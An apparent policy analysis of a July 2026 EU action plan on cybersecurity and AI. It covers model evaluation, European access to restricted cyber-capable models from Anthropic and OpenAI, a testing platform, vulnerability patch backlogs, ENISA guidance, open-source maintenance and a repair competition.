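A European evaluator could offer these companies a test that the AI Office is likely to accept. If the evaluator scored well on the office's criteria and used methods the office knew, its report might spare a company further questions or a second round of tests. The evaluator could also recruit from Europe's cybersecurity specialists, whose skills the Commission considers strong enough for Europe to lead in this field.

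The Commission wants the evaluator to help companies comply and also to support the AI Office's regulatory work. Companies may therefore regard it as part of the regulator and show it only what they must. The call could make this less likely by giving the evaluator its own management and setting clear limits on what it passes to the AI Office before the final report. Too much separation would also be a problem, because the AI Office needs to hear about serious dangers quickly.

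A foreign government could also block the evaluator's access to models. The US order in June cut off AISI's access despite AISI's close work with Anthropic, and a similar order would probably do the same to a European body.

Virkkunen said that Europe "cannot rely only on non-European solutions" for capabilities critical to its security. For evaluation, the Commission asks only that "some" of the expertise and infrastructure be inside the EU. The plan does not specify whether British or American evaluators may take part in the call, perhaps through a European subsidiary. Excluding them would make it easier to keep sensitive findings in the EU, but would rule out most of the leading organisations.

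### Cooperation with the UK, the G7 and NATO

The Commission expects the EU to develop its evaluation methods with other countries. Its AI Office already belongs to the Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by AISI, in which the safety and security institutes of partner countries develop common methods for evaluating advanced models. If members used similar tests, the AI Office could make more use of results from the UK or the US, and companies would not have to repeat every test in each country. Even with common methods, companies and foreign governments could keep their results secret from regulators.

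The Commission also wants the G7 group of large advanced economies to cooperate on standards and evaluation for these models. It plans to work through the G7's groups on digital technology and cybersecurity, and it invites G7 members to help secure open-source software and adapt how they handle vulnerabilities. Model evaluation will be a priority in its talks with individual partner countries. The Commission also wants governments to regularly discuss security, evaluation and responsible release with the leading AI developers.

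The EU will expand its existing exchanges with NATO on how advanced AI affects cyber operations, partly through a planned NATO centre of excellence on AI. This could be useful because some of the best evidence about AI and hacking may be classified. In June, for example, Europeans learned of the American claims about Mythos and the NSA's networks from a senator's remarks and a magazine article.

All this is vaguer than Key Action 1, with no dates or promised results. It also leaves out some important developers, including Chinese companies that publish capable open models, because China belongs to neither the G7 nor NATO. China does belong to the United Nations, but the plan says only that the EU will "continue engaging" there.

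## The July plan: access to restricted models and a place to test them

Even if a European testing body told a power grid operator how dangerous a model is, the operator would still need the provider's permission to use the model on its own software. In the plan, the European Commission complains that this access increasingly depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions". It accepts that safety may justify restrictions, but objects that providers often do not explain their criteria or how an organisation can get access, and that this may delay European authorities and infrastructure operators.

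The Commission promises guidance and a testing platform by the end of 2026. Under Key Action 2, it will write the guidance, called the Blueprint, with ENISA on how providers can give Europeans access to restricted models. Under Key Action 3, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre will build a secure platform where organisations can try out AI models on security tasks.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose users

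The complaint was fairly accurate about Anthropic in July. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that when the company expanded Project Glasswing in June, it published one rough criterion, the number of people a successful attack could affect, but declined to name the 150 new members. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* reports that an unnamed source told the *Financial Times* the new members came from countries including Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. A grid operator that was not on the list had no way to find out why, or whether a neighbouring operator was on it.

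OpenAI let people apply for access, and in April it began to offer stronger cyber abilities to users who passed stricter identity checks (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists what the company considers: the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is vague enough to justify almost any decision.

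Anthropic has since become much more specific. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised on 6 October 2026, has three levels of access to its Mythos models and to versions of its other models with fewer safeguards:

| Level | Permitted work | Users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
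| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

To get Red Team Access, an organisation must run background checks and let staff use only devices it controls. Its testers must also prove their skills, for instance with a professional certificate or a redacted report of an earlier test. Applicants can read these criteria and prepare for them, so the Commission's complaint is weaker than it was in July.

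Anthropic still reviews every application for Specialized Access, the highest level, "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It doesn't explain what the government looks for or whether the government can reject an application. A European company that wants to simulate an attack on its own power grid may therefore have to satisfy US officials first.

OpenAI now has two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Both require an identity check, continuous monitoring and a binding agreement, and since September 2026 also a hardware security key, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. The choice of level matters because, for the most sensitive work, Blue users get hardly more than the public does. In one test, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of a set of sensitive requests and the Blue version about 2 percent, whereas an older specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber,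 had answered 57.3 percent.

One of OpenAI's rules openly favours Americans. The company promises to approve every verified US government entity for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price (OpenAI). Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the company has also announced partnerships with France, Germany, Poland and EU institutions.

Access to one model does not guarantee access to the next. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). OpenAI again limited initial access to a small number of approved customers when it released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026).

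Many organisations may not need direct access. In August, Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into security products that return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this is much safer, because users who cannot write instructions to the model cannot steer it towards an attack. A hospital with two IT staff would probably prefer a list of patches to direct access. But the product's maker still depends on Anthropic, so the hospital could lose its security scans if the maker lost access to the model.

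### What the Blueprint will contain

The Blueprint will cover EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. For each group, the Commission wants to set out criteria for access and describe how to identify the organisations that meet them. It also wants security criteria to prevent criminals from reaching the model through a European user.

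The Commission does not say which type of organisation should get access first. This is a serious gap if a provider offers Europe only fifty places, because a national cybersecurity agency, a bank and a university laboratory could all meet the criteria.

The Blueprint should also include a "mechanism to streamline" access for eligible organisations, through which providers would tell Europeans early about planned access programmes. A few weeks' notice could help, since an organisation may need that long to buy security keys, vet its staff and isolate the computers it will use. ENISA's access to Mythos took longer partly because it first had to agree on security arrangements.

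Organisations with access to the same model would use the same mechanism to share what they learn. For example, two grid operators could compare which instructions produce the fewest false alarms. Sharing details of unpatched flaws would be riskier, because each additional recipient could leak them. The plan mentions sharing only among organisations with access, although those without it may need the lessons more.

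### A grid operator gets access and loses it

Suppose the Commission has published the Blueprint on time. In early 2027, the company that runs a mid-sized member state's high-voltage grid wants to use a restricted American model to check the software that opens and closes circuit breakers in its substations.

If the provider is Anthropic, Defense Access would let the operator scan the code and confirm that the flaws are real. Anthropic considers this level enough for most operators of critical infrastructure. But the operator also wants to test whether an attacker could get from an office computer to the circuit breakers. Its staff would have to attack the control network themselves, and they would probably need Specialized Access to do so.

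The operator gets access in March, and the model reports 200 possible flaws. By May, engineers have dealt with 60. The US government then requires a licence for every foreign user, as it did in June 2026, and the operator loses access to the model. It still has its saved reports, but it can no longer use the model to help sort the remaining 140 into real flaws and false alarms.

Some of its findings may also still be on American servers. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic normally keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic is preparing an option for customers to store this data themselves. That option could matter as much as access itself to a company whose conversations describe weaknesses in a national power grid.

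| Stage | What the Commission specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying | Grid operators are among the organisations covered | Who confirms that an operator qualifies, and who goes first if places are scarce |
| Security check | The Blueprint should contain security criteria | How strict they are, and whether a provider would accept a European check instead of its own |
| Decision | A mechanism should speed up access | Any deadline, reasons for a refusal or right of appeal |
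| Use | Organisations with access should share knowledge | What they may share, and how they protect it |
| Loss of access | The Blueprint should define actions at EU level | The actions, who starts them and how quickly |

The Commission could fill the first gap fairly easily. Anthropic asks infrastructure operators seeking Red Team Access for their listing in a sector registry. NIS2 already requires each member state to keep a list of the organisations the directive covers, but governments often keep these lists confidential. The Blueprint could let a national authority confirm to a provider that an operator is on the list without disclosing the rest of it.

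### Why a provider might follow voluntary guidance

The Blueprint creates no new duties for providers, so they will follow it only if they expect to benefit. The most obvious benefit is easier vetting. In the autumn, Anthropic was taking longer than its two-week target to review applications for Red Team Access because demand was high. If ENISA or a national authority reliably checked European applicants first, a provider could approve them with less work and sell more.

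This works only if the European checks resemble those that providers already make. If the Blueprint added a second application form, European users would be worse off than before. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2026) warns that if European and American processes diverge, AI companies may have to go through several inconsistent ones, which would delay the tools defenders need.

The Commission also connects the Blueprint with the Code of Practice. A signatory that followed the Blueprint could cite it when explaining to the AI Office how it reduces the risk of misuse. But a company that gave nobody from Europe access to its restricted models could claim to be even more careful.

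The size of the European market, around 450 million people according to The Record, is another incentive for providers. They want to sell their ordinary models there and may want good relations with the Commission, even though it cannot fine them for refusing a grid operator access to a restricted model.

The US government has more influence. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (teiss). He would presumably also dislike a European list of preferred customers, but he would be free to ignore it. If the US government opposed access for a European operator, a provider would have little reason to risk a conflict to follow voluntary guidance.

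The Blueprint is therefore most likely to help where a provider already wants European customers but finds them hard to check. Hundreds of organisations could be in that position. The Blueprint would not have got the Commission access to Mythos in April, when both the provider and the White House had reservations.

### What to do when the model stops answering

A restricted model runs on the provider's computers, so nothing ENISA or the Commission does in Europe can restore access once the provider blocks European accounts. Any useful contingency measure has to be in place beforehand.

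An older model from the same provider is the easiest fallback. Anthropic's older public models stayed online in June 2026. The loss in quality may be tolerable. In Anthropic's own tests of how well models rediscover known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3 percent. But the grid operator would need permission to use the older model with reduced safeguards, and the fallback would fail if a government blocked all of the provider's models.

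A second provider would help if the first went out of business, had an outage or ended the contract. The operator would have to apply to both companies in advance, since approval from Anthropic does not count at OpenAI. A second American provider offers much less protection against action by the US government, as the limits on GPT-5.6 showed in June.

An open model is the only fallback that a foreign government cannot switch off. The operator can download it, run it offline on computers in Europe and keep the findings private. Some of the strongest open models are Chinese. The German Marshall Fund reports that the most capable Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Many European grid operators would hesitate to rely on a Chinese model, but the risk is fairly limited if the model runs on an isolated computer and only suggests patches, with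 an engineer checking each one. Finding the computing power and skilled staff to run it is the greater obstacle.

Better contract terms could reduce the damage, but they cannot guarantee access. OpenAI's standard terms for trusted access allow it to suspend or end the service "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A large customer might negotiate a notice period, a refund and a copy of all its results. But no provider would promise to disobey its own government, and an order like the one in June would override a notice period.

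The grid operator could best prepare by saving every result immediately and testing an open model on the same code while the restricted one is still available. It would then know roughly which flaws the open model misses. This takes time and money, and a company is unlikely to do it unless a supervisor asks.

The Commission could keep a confidential register of which critical organisations use which models. If the US government again exempted a list of named organisations from an order, the Commission could propose vetted European operators for that list on the first day, though the US government would still make the decision.

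Governments could also agree on access rules in advance. The G7 discussed a framework for giving "trusted partners" access at its June summit in France, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law found no concrete progress when it reviewed the plan. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group in which the EU and the United States would settle disputes over AI export controls before anyone loses access. Such an agreement could protect European users better than any technical fallback except an open model, but the Commission cannot make one alone. It says only that the Blueprint will serve as a basis for international cooperation.

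### Buying access together

The Commission will also explore joint procurement, in which several governments or organisations buy something under one contract, for cases when Europeans need timely access to advanced AI "for general use". It does not define that phrase or set aside any money for this.

Joint buying works less well for restricted models than for vaccines or gas, because access is harder to divide among the buyers. According to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a purchase or commercial agreement alone does not guarantee access, because the company approves each customer. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers from sharing or selling their access without written consent, so the Commission could not simply buy a thousand accounts and distribute them to hospitals.

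It could still negotiate a framework contract that lets each approved organisation buy on the same terms. A group of governments might obtain lower prices, or a promise to return all data after a cut-off, that a regional grid operator could not get alone. They might also get OpenAI to remove a clause in its standard terms that makes customers pay third-party claims, without the usual limit on liability, if someone misuses their access. Small public bodies may find that clause harder to accept than the price. Mythos 5.2 costs 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens.

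### The testing platform

Even an organisation with access should not test a new model directly on a power grid. Industrial control equipment can be decades old, and an aggressive scan may crash it. The platform in Key Action 3 would give public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure a safer place to test how well a model works.

Much of the testing would take place in cyber ranges, the simulated networks in which evaluators test whether a model can break in. The grid operator would use one to see whether a model can help keep intruders out. The operator might build a replica of a substation's network and plant 20 flaws in it. If the model found 17 but also reported 90 that did not exist, the operator would learn how much work checking the model's reports would take. The operator could also install a patch the model suggested and check that the circuit breakers still opened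 in time.

The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies could contribute theirs through public pledges and might receive summaries of the test results in return. This offer may not appeal much to an energy company with a good replica of its own network, since an outsider could learn from the replica how to attack the real network.

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre would organise the platform with other bodies, including CERT-EU, Europol and the member states. ENISA would decide who may use it and would combine the results, in coordination with the Centre. Participants would pay their own costs, choose their own tools and take responsibility for their methods. The Commission gives no budget for the platform itself. Large operators could probably afford to take part, but a small water company would need help with money and expertise.

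Participants would also bring their own access keys, the codes that identify a customer to a model provider, so the platform itself would not give anyone access to a model. An operator that Anthropic has turned down could not test Mythos there, and a foreign order that cut off access would also stop the tests. Without a working Blueprint, many participants could test only public and open models. Those tests would still be useful because most organisations will use such models anyway.

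The providers' rules may cause practical problems too. By default, Anthropic's programme covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, so it may not cover testing on a range owned by someone else. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require temporary credentials for Defense Access instead of ordinary access keys. ENISA would need to support these credentials and might have to ask each provider to approve testing on the platform.

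The results will be difficult to combine if everyone uses different methods. Suppose a bank reports that one model caught 80 percent of simulated intrusions, and a railway reports 60 percent for another. The difference could come from the models, the networks or the instructions each company wrote. ENISA could solve this by asking participants to run a small set of common tests alongside their own, though the Commission does not propose this. ENISA would then have better evidence for the advice it has to publish on using AI models securely.

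The Commission insists that these tests are separate from evaluations under the AI Act and need different skills and resources. Operators use the platform to find out whether a model is good enough for a particular job, such as sorting alarms, while evaluators under the Act assess how much harm a model could do and how well the provider's safeguards prevent it. A model could be too unreliable for an operator and still be dangerous. If it finds a real flaw once in every hundred attempts, it would be useless to an engineer who has to check the other ninety-nine, but a criminal could let it run all night and exploit the flaws it finds.

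A provider therefore cannot use good results from the platform to prove that it complies with the Act. The Commission does not explain what should happen if a participant accidentally discovers that a model can do something dangerous. ENISA would run the platform and the AI Office supervises the provider, so the two bodies would need an agreed way to pass on such a finding, and the participant's confidentiality rules would have to allow it.

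## The July plan: fixing software flaws faster

The second pillar of the plan covers the slower work that follows the search for flaws. A grid operator that uses a restricted AI model to find 200 possible flaws still has to check them, get them fixed and install the patches. AI speeds up this work less than it speeds up the search, and the European Commission writes that applying patches is a greater challenge than releasing them.

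Under Key Action 4, ENISA will publish advice on AI-powered attacks. Under Key Action 5, the Commission, ENISA, governments and industry will update the databases and rules for handling flaws. Key Action 6 is a campaign to help the people who maintain important open-source software. The competition for AI systems that help repair flaws belongs to the third pillar.

### How a backlog grows

The numbers in this example are invented. The developers of a widely used program receive 10 reports of flaws a week and fix 10. Then outsiders start scanning the program with AI, and the reports triple to 30 a week. The developers start using AI too, and now fix 15 flaws a week.

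| Weeks since the change | Reports received | Flaws fixed | Backlog | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 4 weeks |
| 13 | 390 | 195 | 195 | 13 weeks |
| 26 | 780 | 390 | 390 | 26 weeks |
| 52 | 1,560 | 780 | 780 | 52 weeks |

The developers fix more flaws than ever, but the backlog still grows by 15 a week. If they work through the reports in order, by week 13 a new report will wait about 90 days for a fix. People who find flaws commonly publish them after 90 days, so from then on they would be publishing unfixed flaws.

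Fixing flaws in the order they are reported is a poor strategy. If only 5 of the week's 30 reports describe dangerous flaws, the developers can fix those within days and let the others wait. But they first have to identify those five, which takes time they could spend on repairs.

Anthropic's scans of open-source software show a backlog of this kind. By 22 May 2026, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. That is an average of about 150 new reports and 23 patches a week. The number of flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

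The comparison is approximate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates from the November totals. It had also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some of these may be false alarms.

In June, Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch. Many reports were only weeks old then, but by November every report from before 22 May was more than five months old, so recency no longer explains the missing patches for those flaws. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 flaws, more than 900 would have remained unpatched, though some of these may be duplicates or false alarms.

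Maintainers have seen only some of the possible flaws the models found. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Faster review would therefore give maintainers even more work.

Claude's own severity ratings are an unreliable guide to which flaws are urgent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent of the same flaws that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported them. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data for deciding which flaws to fix first, but anyone can check the comparison against Anthropic's published records.

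### How fast attackers and defenders are

The first attack on a software flaw came an average of one day before the patch in 2024 and seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The number of newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers were confirmed to have exploited also rose, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025 (Rapid7, 2026).

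Meanwhile, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data had completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, compared with 38 percent a year earlier. One likely reason is that the median organisation had about 50 percent more critical flaws to deal with, a figure that the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* takes from the same study.

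These figures are hard to reconcile with the German Marshall Fund's report that average repair times fell by roughly 47 percent in 2025. The two sources probably cover different organisations and kinds of repair. Verizon's data seems more relevant to the problem the Commission describes because it includes flaws that attackers were using.

Organisations were already falling behind on fixing software flaws before Mythos. Verizon's data predates the surge in AI-assisted discovery, so AI did not cause the slowdown Verizon measured.

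The 146 exploited flaws are also a tiny share of the tens of thousands that researchers disclose each year. An organisation that could identify those few early and patch them within days would be much safer, even if it left many others unpatched for longer. It would still need other defences against attacks that begin before a patch exists.

### Key Action 4: ENISA's advice

From the third quarter of 2026, ENISA is to publish and maintain advice on resisting AI-powered attacks and on using AI securely in defence. The Commission wants ENISA to consider the needs of small companies and to work with financial supervisors and other EU bodies.

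ENISA published an initial set of recommendations, *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era* (2026), on the same day as the plan. It had been circulating drafts among national authorities since May, and it intends to revise the recommendations to match the plan.

The paper gives an extreme example of how quickly the workload can grow. One company registered about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and almost 500 in the first quarter of 2026. After it began using frontier AI tools, it registered about 500 a day. ENISA does not name the company or say how long that rate lasted.

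ENISA thinks getting permission to install a patch may now take longer than the technical work. In many organisations, a committee has to approve changes to important systems, which may take days, while an attacker needs only minutes. ENISA suggests that critical services may have to install patches automatically, even though an update will sometimes break something.

ENISA also wants people to review what AI security tools decide, which conflicts with fixing flaws faster if the review takes as long as the committee did. A hospital could update its public website automatically and have an engineer approve each change to the computers in intensive care, but ENISA gives no rule for deciding which systems need approval.

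Organisations should assume that an attacker is already inside their network. ENISA recommends dividing networks into separate parts and moving towards zero trust, an approach in which every user and device must prove its right to access something, even from inside the network. It also recommends using AI to search continuously for combinations of weaknesses. Older systems that no longer get patches need to be isolated and monitored until they are replaced.

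ENISA wants security teams to aim to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes. A large bank might manage this, but a hospital with two IT staff would have to buy it as a service. ENISA acknowledges that small organisations often lack the money and skills to patch faster, and that small software makers may not be able to afford AI tools to test their products.

Some recommendations are for governments. National authorities should scan critical infrastructure themselves and make operators confirm every year that they meet basic zero-trust requirements. They should also prepare for many serious incidents at once, because they could receive more mandatory reports than their staff can handle.

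At EU level, ENISA proposes common tests of AI models' hacking abilities. It also suggests that authorities and operators could remove identifying details from their incident reports, malware samples and other security data, then use the data to train European defensive AI. ENISA thinks this data could give Europe leverage in negotiations with AI providers. That is plausible, since good records of real attacks are scarce, but companies may report less openly if they expect their reports to become training data.

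ENISA also warns that it, manufacturers and national response teams may need more capacity to handle a large wave of new flaws. The Commission does not promise ENISA any extra staff in the plan.

### Key Action 5: databases, priorities and disclosure rules

In Key Action 5, the Commission promises only to "cooperate" with member states, ENISA and industry from the third quarter of 2026 to adapt existing practices and tools to AI. In the preceding chapter, it says more specifically that ENISA should ensure the European Union Vulnerability Database and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting platform can handle AI-assisted discovery of flaws, and should improve how they exchange data with other systems.

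The database lists publicly known flaws, the products they affect and the available fixes. ENISA expects it to be useful alongside the reporting platform. The database could show that many products depend on the same weak component, and the platform's reports of exploited flaws could show whether real attacks contradict a manufacturer's security claims.

Most security tools identify flaws by their number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a global catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE runs with US government money. In April 2025, MITRE's contract came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. The European database assigns its own numbers and lists CVE numbers beside them. It also takes much of its information from CVE, so it could only partly replace it if CVE stopped.

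The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, agrees in *Keeping Europe safe and advancing Open Source* that it is risky for the world to depend on a catalogue that one government funds. But it complains that the European system is poorly aligned with CVE, and asks ENISA to work with MITRE on a federated system, in which several organisations would share the work. This seems better than two competing catalogues. If one flaw has two numbers and a hospital's software fails to match them, its staff may investigate the flaw twice or think they have already patched it.

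The Commission also wants EU-wide guidance on what to patch first. ENISA's paper recommends two existing tools for this. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange is a format in which a manufacturer can state whether a flaw in a component affects its product. For example, if two hundred hospitals use appointment software that contains a flawed image library but never uses the flawed part, one statement from the manufacturer could spare them all an emergency update.

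Such predictions have limits. ENISA points out that attackers can combine several low-risk flaws into a working attack, and the latest AI models are good at finding these combinations. Guidance that ranks flaws one at a time could therefore give low priority to flaws that are dangerous together.

The Commission also asks member states to revise their national policies on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the NIS Cooperation Group to revise its guidance, and the EU to review the international standards behind them. The Commission does not say what the new rules should be.

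The main choice is how long someone who finds a flaw should wait before publishing it. Anthropic follows the convention of publishing 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. AI is a reason to shorten these periods, because a criminal with a similar model may find the same flaw in the meantime. But overloaded maintainers need more time, and publishing a flaw before they can fix it mostly helps attackers.

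A single new deadline would probably suit neither situation. The rules could instead set a short deadline for flaws that attackers already exploit and a longer one for the rest. Anyone who sends AI-generated reports in bulk could also be asked to check them first, agree on a pace with the maintainers and suggest a patch.

The Commission offers least on installing patches, the step it considers hardest. It asks member states to speed up installation through existing networks such as the NIS Cooperation Group and calls this a matter of "utmost urgency", but it sets no target. It also tells operators to patch more often. In May, the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation based in Brussels, wrote that many operators see patching as a disruption to be minimised, and that changing this culture may be one of the hardest short-term challenges. A national supervisor could help by publishing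 how long hospitals take to install critical patches, which would at least show where the delays are.

### Key Action 6: the open-source campaign

The Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign is the most concrete of the three actions. ENISA is to start a pilot in the last quarter of 2026 and expand it if it works.

ENISA first has to decide which software matters most. It will map the open-source components on which critical infrastructure depends, a task from the Open Source Strategy of 3 June. In that strategy, the European Commission expects to use the component lists manufacturers must prepare under the Cyber Resilience Act. That duty does not start until December 2027, so the pilot will have to rely on a preliminary list based on agreed criteria.

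ENISA will then match projects on the list with voluntary sponsors. A sponsor could be a government, CERT-EU, a power company or a manufacturer, and could provide skilled staff or AI tools. The two volunteers who maintain the file-reading library in the hospital example might get an engineer from a medical software company one day a week. The engineer could check incoming reports and write patches, but the volunteers would still decide which changes to accept.

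ENISA will also build a catalogue of AI-powered services that help patch open-source software. The plan does not specify whether maintainers will get these services for free. If they have to pay, the catalogue will be of little use to people who maintain software in their spare time.

Governments and other eligible users can also use the private companies in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve to scan the open-source components in critical infrastructure. A scan could find that a hospital is running an outdated library, which the hospital can fix by updating it. But if the scans find new flaws in the library, the two volunteers who maintain it will get more reports. The Commission should therefore require the companies to help write the patches too, which it does not do now.

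### What the Black Duck figures measure

The Commission says it starts with open source because reportedly "98% of the total codebase contains open source". A codebase is all the code that makes up a program. The Commission adds that about 80 percent of codebases in critical infrastructure industries have a high- or critical-risk vulnerability. The figures come from Black Duck's *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026), based on the security company's own audits.

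Black Duck examined 947 commercial codebases between November 2024 and October 2025 and found open-source code in 98 percent of them. A program with one small open-source component would count toward that figure just as much as one built almost entirely from such components. The figure therefore doesn't show that nearly all code is open source, although the Commission's wording could be read that way.

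The figure for vulnerabilities is, if anything, too low for the industries the Commission lists, where it ranges from 80 percent for internet and software infrastructure to 89 percent for energy, with healthcare at 88 percent. However, the sample is not representative of European critical infrastructure. Customers had submitted the code for company takeovers, legal compliance or internal risk checks, and the industry labels cover companies that make software for a sector as well as those that run its essential services. A flaw may also be in a part of the codebase that the program never uses.

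Black Duck looked for known flaws, many of which already had patches. Four flaws in jQuery, a tool used on many websites, each appeared in about a quarter of the codebases, years after fixes came out. At least one component was outdated in 93 percent of codebases. Much of the problem is therefore that companies do not install updates that maintainers have already written.

The campaign would do little about that, because a sponsor can help the two volunteers release a patch sooner, but the appointment software will stay vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the new version and the hospitals install it. The Cyber Resilience Act should put more pressure on manufacturers from December 2027. The figures still support the Commission's broader point that a flaw in one popular component can affect many products.

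### What maintainers need

Early in 2026, maintainers mostly complained about bad AI-written reports, each of which could look convincing and take hours to disprove. The maintainers of cURL stopped paying for reports in January. Even a strong model like Mythos can waste maintainers' time. Garrity recounts that of five Mythos findings about cURL, three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

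ENISA has since heard from industry that the reports have become much better. Better reports make software safer in the long run, but they do not reduce the maintainers' workload, because a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a false one. Maintainers have to reproduce the flaw, write a patch, check that the patch does not cause another flaw, and release a new version.

Projects with paid staff can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla, which employs the developers of the open-source browser Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. By 22 May, the 281 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws had patched only 97 in total. Anthropic also reports that business customers used its model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the faster pace largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually rely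 on volunteers.

When the Eclipse Foundation published its views in May, it had used Mythos for a month and believed it was the only EU-based organisation with access. It found that good working methods and human oversight mattered at least as much as the model. It asked Europe to invest in supporting maintainers, checking patches and getting them installed. Giving a project access to a better model without people to handle the results would leave most of these needs unmet.

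The sponsorship scheme could supply some of those people, but companies that depend on a library have as much reason to leave the work to others as to help maintain it. If two hundred hospitals and their software supplier all rely on the same library, each benefits from a sponsor's work whether or not it contributes. Companies may also prefer to sponsor well-known projects over the obscure ones that most need help. ENISA could reduce this problem by publishing which projects on its list have no sponsor, though that would also help attackers find targets.

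Maintainers also need to trust the people a sponsor sends. Black Duck found that 34 percent of the malicious open-source packages it identified were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, often through a maintainer's account. A stranger who offers to help with security could be planning such a takeover. ENISA would need to vet sponsors, and a new helper should not be able to release software alone.

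A sponsor can leave when its budget or priorities change, but the library will need maintenance for as long as hospitals use it. The Open Source Initiative has asked for a European Sovereign Tech Fund to pay for ongoing maintenance. In its June statement, *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package*, it welcomed the Commission's planned Open Source Maintenance Instrument as an answer to such requests. The Commission intends to use the campaign's results when designing this instrument, and will measure what share of the critical components on its list the instrument supports, according to the annex to its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026).

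The funding amount is still uncertain. The Commission estimates that the whole Open Source Strategy will need 2 billion euros over seven years, but this includes private money and measures such as training and support for start-ups. The DropTimes' *EU Open Source Strategy Backs Public Code With Procurement and Maintenance Measures* points out that the figure is an estimate of the investment needed, not a fund that maintainers can apply to. Until the instrument has a budget, the two volunteers will depend on finding a sponsor.

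## The July plan: European AI models, computing power and money

A sponsor can lend an open-source project an engineer for one day a week, but there are far too few such engineers to patch all the outstanding flaws. In the plan's third pillar, the Commission therefore wants Europe to build AI systems that do more of the patching and, in time, to build its own frontier models.

The three key actions in this pillar are fairly modest. Key Action 7 is a competition, Key Action 8 offers time on public supercomputers, and Key Action 9 trains security staff. No key action commits the Commission to building a frontier model, which would cost far more than everything else in the plan.

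### Key Action 7: a competition for repairing flaws

The Commission plans to launch an EU Grand Challenge on using AI to fix security vulnerabilities in the last quarter of 2026. The press release *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a competition for companies, researchers and other organisations. The Commission also wants open-source communities and critical infrastructure operators to take part.

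The result should be an AI system that helps security teams through the whole repair process. For the flaw in the two volunteers' library, it could reproduce the attack, write a patch, test it with the appointment software and help two hundred hospitals install it. The Commission wants to test promising systems in realistic conditions and then make them available across Europe.

The plan sets no prize, budget or rules for the competition. It also leaves open whether a winning system may rely on an American AI model. If so, a foreign government could disable Europe's new repair tool too.

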